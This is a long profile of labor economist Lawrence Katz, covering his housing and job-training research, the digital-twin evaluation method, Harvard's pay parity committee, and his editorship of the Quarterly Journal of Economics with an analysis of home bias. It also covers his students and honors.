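Katz co-founded J-PAL North America in 2013 with Amy Finkelstein, a health economist and his former student. The center's early programs included an initiative on health care delivery, and in 2019 it added one on the future of work. It is also funding an experiment by Katz and other researchers on a Boston program that gives low-income families long-term mentoring. The experiment is due to run until 2027.

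Much of the center's research on jobs concerns sectoral training, which prepares people for a particular industry with the help of its employers. A company may be reluctant to teach skills its competitors want, because they can hire the trainees away, but a nonprofit or community college can train people for the whole industry. Katz told Clement in 2017 that two randomized experiments had found earnings gains of 15 to 30 percent after a few years. He later joined a trial of the Pursuit Fellowship. WorkRise, the project's funder, says the fellowship trains adults from poorer communities for well-paid technology jobs.

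Because researchers can't randomly assign students to colleges, Katz, David Deming, Goldin and two colleagues randomly varied the kind of college listed on fictitious résumés. They sent more than 10,000 applications to business and health care employers in five cities. A bachelor's degree from a for-profit college drew 22 percent fewer replies than one from a public college that admits most applicants. For jobs that did not require a degree, it drew no more replies than having no degree. The experiment measured only employers' first response, so it can't show how for-profit graduates do after they are hired.

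### Helping families move, or rebuilding where they live

By the time of the 2016 results, the United States was spending more than $40 billion a year on housing assistance for low-income families, yet families used about 80 percent of vouchers in areas of high or moderately high poverty. They might have preferred to stay in those areas to be near relatives or work, or they might have wanted to leave but been unable to find a landlord who would accept them.

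Katz, Chetty and four colleagues tested these explanations with the housing authorities of Seattle and surrounding King County. Some voucher families, chosen by lottery, received information about neighborhoods where poor children had tended to do well, and personal help with searching and dealing with landlords. All the families could use their vouchers wherever they liked. In the published results, 53 percent of the families who received the help moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15 percent of the control group.

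The share of families who stayed in other areas fell from 85 to 47 percent, so nearly half of those who would have stayed without help had no firm preference for living there. Families who moved were mostly staying in their new neighborhoods and said they liked them, but the trial does not yet show how the moves affected children.

Vouchers can't move everyone, and they leave the old neighborhood as it was. *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026), which Katz wrote with six other researchers, studies an effort to rebuild public housing instead. Between 1993 and 2010, the federal HOPE VI program and its private partners spent $17 billion to demolish 262 run-down public housing projects and replace them with a mix of subsidized and market-rate homes.

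The government did not choose projects by lottery, but it could not afford to rebuild every one in poor condition, so the researchers compared changes in outcomes at rebuilt projects with changes at similar projects that were not rebuilt. Average household income in the rebuilt neighborhoods rose 45 percent relative to the others, entirely because better-off people moved in. The adults who had lived there before earned no more than they would have otherwise.

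Children who moved into the rebuilt public housing later earned 16 percent more than children in the matched projects, and the boys were 20 percent less likely to go to prison or jail. Better-prepared families might have been getting into the new buildings, so the researchers also compared children by how long they had lived there, including siblings who had arrived at different ages. Each year in a rebuilt project raised a child's later household income by about 2.8 percent, or 14 percent over the typical stay of five years. The researchers extrapolated from this to a 50 percent increase for a whole childhood.

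The yearly benefit was about twice as large for teenagers as for children under 12. This can be reconciled with Moving to Opportunity because the children in both kinds of project had moved in, so the harm from moving largely cancels out of the comparison. In the housing experiment, by contrast, most of the control group's teenagers had been able to stay where they were.

Children gained most from the rebuilding where others of their age, sex and race living within a mile came from better-off families, and gained nothing where those neighbors came from the poorest families. Phone-location data and Facebook friendships also showed more contact with the surrounding area after rebuilding. Chetty and colleagues conclude that the old projects had been socially isolated and that ending the isolation produced much of the benefit.

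They put the public cost at $168,200 per rebuilt home and the children's extra lifetime earnings from the first ten years at $218,800. The comparison leaves out the overall loss of housing and the harm to families whom the demolitions forced to move. Those omissions matter in deciding whether to repeat the program, even if the estimate for the children is right.

Katz titled his January 2026 presidential address to the American Economic Association "Neighborhood Effects and Missing Markets for Opportunity". Economists say a market is missing when people would gain from a trade but have no way to make it. In what could be an example, Katz told the Harvard Gazette a few months earlier that voters in each town protect their property values by blocking apartments, while the families who would like to live there have no vote. He thought states could reduce segregation by limiting these local bans.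 His concern with the issue goes back to his undergraduate research on housing.

### When can data replace a lottery?

Experiments are slow and expensive, and fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 5,000 job-training programs in the United States have ever been tested in one. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026), Katz and his co-authors returned to LaLonde's question with much better data. They first circulated the paper in August 2026 and revised it in October.

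LaLonde's surveys had covered thousands of people, while the new study used tax records for 327 million. For each training program, the researchers fitted a machine-learning model to data on people in the same counties who had not enrolled. The model predicted their later earnings from their industry, age, family, neighborhood and five years of past earnings. The researchers then used it to predict what each trainee would have earned without the program. This prediction is the trainee's "digital twin", and the average difference between actual and predicted earnings is the estimated effect. A second model, which predicts who enrolls, corrects for errors in the first.

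Unmeasured traits such as motivation could still bias the answer. Instead of assuming that they didn't, the researchers compared their estimates with the results of 37 randomized experiments. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.93. An estimate can go wrong through bias or through the luck of a small sample, and the two combine as follows:

total error² = bias² + sampling error²

For the digital twins, the typical bias was $1,717 a year and the typical total error was $2,073, which implies a sampling error of about $1,160. A randomized experiment should have no selection bias, but these experiments were small, so their typical sampling error was $2,126. The new method was therefore about as accurate as the experiments. LaLonde's older approach had a typical bias of $4,485 on the same programs.

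The method can also estimate a program's effects in years that its experiment did not cover. A 2013–14 trial of Year Up United, which trains young adults and places them in internships, found that the program raised earnings by $9,627 a year, and the digital-twin estimate was $10,116. For people who enrolled in other years, the estimated gain ranged from $5,198 in 2007 to $12,000 in 2017. It varied widely between cities as well.

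The margin of error is still about $4,000 in either direction, so neither the new method nor a typical experiment could reliably distinguish a program that adds $2,000 a year from one that does nothing. Using the method elsewhere also requires assuming that the bias there resembles the bias in the 37 trials. Chetty and colleagues consider this reasonable only for similar training programs and say that other fields would need their own experiments. A larger dataset does not help if it leaves out the factors that drive selection. In a study of Facebook advertising, the estimates had large biases because the researchers could not see the bidding information that determined who saw each ad.

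Chetty leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs, as the paper discloses. He therefore has an interest in their success, which makes tests by other researchers more valuable.

### The Harvard pay committee

Katz also worked on pay policy at his own university. Harvard had been hiring outside companies to supply janitors, security guards and food service workers. In 2001, protesters demanding a living wage occupied Massachusetts Hall, and the settlement created a committee of students, union members, faculty and administrators. Katz chaired the committee, which issued its final report, *Lower-Paid Workers at Harvard University*, that December.

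Katz told Clement that Harvard contracted out work for two reasons. Some outside firms were better at it. The business school, for instance, wanted a caterer for executives and did not think the student dining service could do the job. Contracting out also let the university pay less than its union wage and avoid providing its expensive benefits.

Under the resulting Wage and Benefits Parity Policy, any part of Harvard could still hire a contractor, but the contractor had to match the wages and benefits of the university's own employees. The policy was meant to let contractors compete on efficiency but not on cheaper labor. Katz pointed to later research on German companies by Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder, who found that workers' pay began to fall after their jobs moved to a contractor, even when they did the same work in the same cafeteria. He continued to help settle labor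 disputes at Harvard, including as a mediator in a 2016 strike.

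## Editing, organizing and teaching, and the honors that followed

Katz became an editor of the QJE in 1991, after only six years of teaching. According to Autor and Deming, he has held the job ever since, except during his time at the Labor Department.

An editor at an economics journal first decides whether to reject a paper immediately, known as a desk rejection, or send it to referees, who are outside experts on its subject. The referees advise the editor, who makes the decision. If a paper is promising, the editor usually asks for revisions and tells the authors which of the referees' demands matter. The authors may then spend months on new tests before the editor decides again.

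The Quarterly Journal of Economics (2025) reported 1,972 new submissions in the year to September 2024. The editors desk-rejected 1,340 of them, or 68 percent, and sent the other 632 to referees. Half of the refereed papers had a first decision within 34 days, and all had one within 92. According to the IMF profile, the journal published 48 papers a year. If that is still right, the QJE publishes about one paper for every 41 it receives.

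The *American Economic Review* received 2,114 submissions in 2025, published 115 papers and rejected 34 percent of submissions without sending them to referees, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog. A paper submitted there is more than twice as likely to be published as one submitted to the QJE, but among papers that reach the referees, the chance is about 8 percent at both journals. These figures are rough, since most papers published in a given year were submitted earlier. The QJE is harder to get into mainly because its editors reject so many papers themselves, which gives them unusual personal control over what it publishes.

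Katz told the IMF that he reads and responds to every submission, which would mean more than five papers a day. Olivier Blanchard, who edited the journal with him for seven years, said that strong editors typically make many enemies but that Katz had not. Chetty said that economists speak of "the Katz effect", meaning Katz's habit of pushing researchers to take risks and follow the data. Blanchard and Chetty have both written papers with Katz.

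### How much of the journal's rise is due to Katz?

Autor and Deming measure Katz's success as an editor by the journal's impact factor, the average number of recent citations per article. For 2021 the standard version is:

impact factor = citations in 2021 to articles from 2019 and 2020 ÷ number of articles published in 2019 and 2020

When Katz became an editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, its impact factor was slightly below the average of the other four leading journals: *Econometrica*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *American Economic Review*. Autor and Deming show that it rose steeply from the mid-1990s and reached almost three times the average of the other four by 2021.

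The Quarterly Journal of Economics' impact factor rose from 5.6 in 2009 to a peak of 19.0 in 2021, then fell to 11.1 in 2023, according to the journal's *About the journal*. In 2023 the QJE dropped to third place among economics journals after seven years in first. Manusights' *Quarterly Journal of Economics Submission Guide*, from a company that reviews manuscripts for authors, puts it back in second place for 2024, at 12.7. Other journals' impact factors also fell after 2021, so the QJE's lead shrank by less than its own impact factor fell.

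A small journal's average also depends heavily on a few successful papers. The QJE publishes 48 articles a year, so its impact factor is calculated by dividing citations by about 96, the number of articles from two years. A paper cited 200 times in a year therefore adds about two points. The same paper would add less than one point at the *American Economic Review*.

*Home Bias in Top Economics Journals* (Bethmann, Bransch and colleagues, 2023) counts the citations that 2,991 articles published in 1995–2015 had received by March 2021. These data can be used to check whether a few highly cited articles explain the QJE's lead.

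| | QJE | *American Economic Review* | *Journal of Political Economy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 857 | 1,342 | 792 |
| Average citations | 252 | 165 | 150 |
| Median citations | 151 | 89 | 76 |
| Articles with a Harvard or MIT author | 34.5% | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| The same, counting authors' past posts and PhDs | 68.3% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The typical QJE article was cited much more than the typical article in the other two journals, so the lead does not come only from a few heavily cited articles. The lead is well short of three to one, though, and the *American Economic Review* published so many more articles that it and the QJE each had roughly 220,000 citations in total.

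Part of the lead may also reflect who writes for the QJE. *Academic in-group bias in economics* (Lutmar and Reingewertz, 2020) covers all five journals for 2006–15. After adjusting for the authors' universities and for features such as an article's length and number of authors, it finds that articles in the *American Economic Review* had slightly more citations than those in the QJE.

Even if the QJE's lead in impact factor is real, it doesn't show how much Katz contributed to it. He is the only editor who has served throughout the journal's rise, but he has always shared the work. Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer were also editors when the rise began, and Katz now has four fellow editors. Authors also send their best papers to the journal with the highest standing, which helps it stay ahead. And economists were turning toward data-heavy research on social questions, which the QJE tended to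 publish. Katz may have encouraged that turn as well as benefited from it. He probably contributed a good deal to the journal's rise.

### Does the QJE favor Harvard and MIT?

James Heckman, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and his colleague Sidharth Moktan see long editorships as a problem. *Study*, a University of Chicago news article about their research, reports that an economist with one article in the five leading journals is 90 percent more likely to receive tenure in a given year, and one with three articles is 370 percent more likely. Heckman argues that young economists therefore choose topics to please editors who stay for many years.

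Heckman and Moktan also found that Harvard affiliates accounted for 24.7 percent of QJE articles in 2000–16 and MIT affiliates for 13.9 percent. At the *Review of Economic Studies*, which changes its editors more often, no university accounted for more than 7.3 percent. Heckman is not a neutral critic, since he sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Political Economy*, which drew 14.3 percent of its articles from his university.

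Harvard and MIT employ many leading economists, so they would have a large share of the articles at any good journal. The *American Economic Review*, which has no home university, is therefore the useful comparison. Bethmann and colleagues found that the two universities' share was about twice as large in the QJE as in the *Review*. The 68.3 percent figure for the QJE, which counts past ties, is less damning than it looks because the equivalent figure for the *Review* is 46.2 percent.

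An editor who has heard a colleague's paper in a seminar may know better than a stranger how good it is, or may be reluctant to reject it. Articles by an editor's colleagues should attract more citations than other articles if closeness improves the editor's judgment, and fewer if it makes the editor lenient.

Bethmann and colleagues tested this by comparing articles by Harvard and MIT authors with articles from other top-ten American departments. In the *American Economic Review*, the median Harvard or MIT article had about 35 percent more citations. In the QJE, it had about 19 percent fewer. In the logarithms that the researchers used, the effect of publishing at home is the difference between the two gaps:

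−0.213 (gap in the QJE) − 0.301 (gap in the *American Economic Review*) = −0.514

Chicago authors, by contrast, did better than other top-ten authors in the *Journal of Political Economy*, so journals do not always publish weaker work from their home departments. The QJE results were also less clear away from the median, since Harvard and MIT articles there were about as likely as those from other top departments to be among the most or least cited of their year. Bethmann and colleagues did not find that the journal took weaker papers from new Harvard and MIT PhDs, though their estimates for this group were imprecise. Lutmar and Reingewertz reached a similar overall result, finding roughly 20 percent fewer citations for Harvard and MIT authors who published in the QJE. The two studies cover many of the same articles, so they are not fully independent evidence.

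Earlier research was more favorable to editors. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) describes a well-known 1994 study by David Laband and Michael Piette, which found that journals accepted more papers by authors with ties to their editors, but that those papers also received more citations. The study used data from the 1980s and examined personal ties to editors across a wider set of journals. *Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (2026) cites a 2011 finding by Glenn Ellison that Harvard faculty were the most cited group of authors in Harvard's own journal. That finding concerns averages, which a few highly cited articles can raise even if the typical Harvard article does worse. Harvard economists also tend to be cited often wherever they publish.

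None of these studies has data on the papers that the QJE rejected. If Harvard economists send the journal many solid papers that just meet its standard, while outsiders send only their best, the Harvard articles would have fewer citations even if the editors treated everyone the same. The recent evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that local ties help the QJE find better papers, but it doesn't prove that the editors hold Harvard economists to a lower standard.

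The studies also don't identify which editor handled each paper, so their findings can't be attributed to Katz in particular. Katz has extensive ties to the journal's authors, and he lists six QJE articles of his own since 1992, including the one with Murphy. A journal would normally have another editor handle such papers.

### Meetings, registries and search committees

From 1986 to 2008, Katz organized the meetings and summer institute of the NBER's Labor Studies program, where labor economists present and criticize unfinished research. His CV lists him as an organizer, not as the program's director. He did direct the NBER's Project on the Well-Being of Children, in 1992 and again from 1994 to 1996. He also helped organize the NBER's 1991–94 project comparing wage structures across countries, which led to a book he edited with Freeman.

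From 2012 to 2024, Katz chaired the committee that oversees the American Economic Association's registry of randomized experiments. Researchers use the registry to record what they plan to test, which makes it harder to drop disappointing results unnoticed. In 2021 he chaired the association's search for a new editor of the *American Economic Review*, a rival of the journal he edited.

### Students and the "most thanked" economist

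Autor and Deming report that Katz had chaired or served on 238 dissertation committees by 2023, more than six a year. By the end of their chapter, they treat all of these students as his advisees, and the IMF likewise credits him with training 239 economists. But a PhD student normally has one main adviser, who chairs the committee, and several other members, whose role can range from shaping the whole project to reading a late draft. Autor and Deming do not say how many of the committees Katz chaired, but he must have supervised fewer students himself than the total suggests, perhaps far fewer.

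Several of the students Autor and Deming name became prominent for quite different work. Steven Levitt, who earned his doctorate at MIT, studied crime and co-wrote the bestseller *Freakonomics*. Chetty used tax records to study whether poor children reach higher incomes as adults. Both won the John Bates Clark Medal, which the American Economic Association gives to an economist under 40. Sendhil Mullainathan is known for research on discrimination and on how poverty affects decisions, and Heidi Williams for work on patents and medical innovation. Autor himself became a leading authority on how automation and Chinese imports affect American workers.

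It is hard to know how much of their success to credit to Katz. Harvard and MIT admit some of the strongest students in the world, and ambitious students seek out well-known advisers, so many of his would have done well anyway. There is better evidence that students valued his help. In 1999 Harvard's Graduate Student Council gave him its first award for excellence in mentoring. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, told the IMF that when she was a graduate student he was always available and could instantly say where a project fitted into existing research.

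Economists often say that Katz is thanked in more papers' acknowledgments than anyone else in their field. Autor and Deming repeat this claim but say they could not rigorously verify it. If it is true, part of the reason is his work as an editor, because authors routinely thank the editor who handled their paper.

The main accounts of Katz's career all rely on Katz himself or people close to him. Autor and Deming, both former students, thank Goldin for comments on their chapter. The IMF profile draws on that chapter and quotes Goldin, former students and co-authors. The other main account is Katz's own CV. These sources mostly agree on dates and posts and are probably reliable on them. But none was written to find his critics, and their agreement that he is generous and influential is weaker evidence than it would be from strangers.

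### Honors

| Year | Honor | What it recognizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | H. Gregg Lewis Prize | Best article in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, for "Layoffs and Lemons" |
| 2001 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Research on the American labor market, along with editing and policy advice |
| 2014 | National Academy of Sciences | Original research, as judged by existing members |
| 2020 | IZA Prize | Outstanding research in labor economics |
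| 2022 | Jacob Mincer Award | Lifetime achievement in labor economics |
| 2025 | President of the American Economic Association | Standing in the profession; also an office with duties |
| 2025 | Clarivate Citation Laureate | Heavily cited research judged to be of Nobel class |
| 2026 | Distinguished Fellow of the American Economic Association | Lifetime contributions; past presidents receive it by custom |

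Most of these honors are for research, but his membership page at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences also credits his work as an editor and policy adviser with shaping the research agenda in his field.

Two of the prizes came from labor economics organizations he belonged to. The IZA Prize comes from a German research institute where he had been a fellow since 2009. The Mincer Award comes from the Society of Labor Economists. He had been the society's president in 2013–14, and he chaired the award committee the year after he won. Such ties are common in a field where the leading researchers also run the societies, but they mean the prizes aren't entirely outside judgments.

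The Clarivate award comes from a company that sells citation data and has no say in the Nobel Prize. Clarivate's *Citation Laureates 2025 in Economics* (2025) honors Katz and Autor together for their research on wages, inequality, education and technology. Mullainathan, who like Autor is a former student of Katz, was also among the five economists chosen that year. Citation counts at least support the choice of Katz. By 2023, according to Autor and Deming, other scholars had cited his work more than 100,000 times, and one database ranked him 67th among the most cited economists of all time.

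Katz was vice president of the American Economic Association in 2019 and president-elect in 2024 before he became president. He was named a Distinguished Fellow because he had held that office. The association has given its past presidents this title since 1965 and can elect up to four other economists each year (American Economic Association, 2026). In 2026 it elected Donald Andrews, N. Gregory Mankiw, Robert Margo and Marjorie McElroy.
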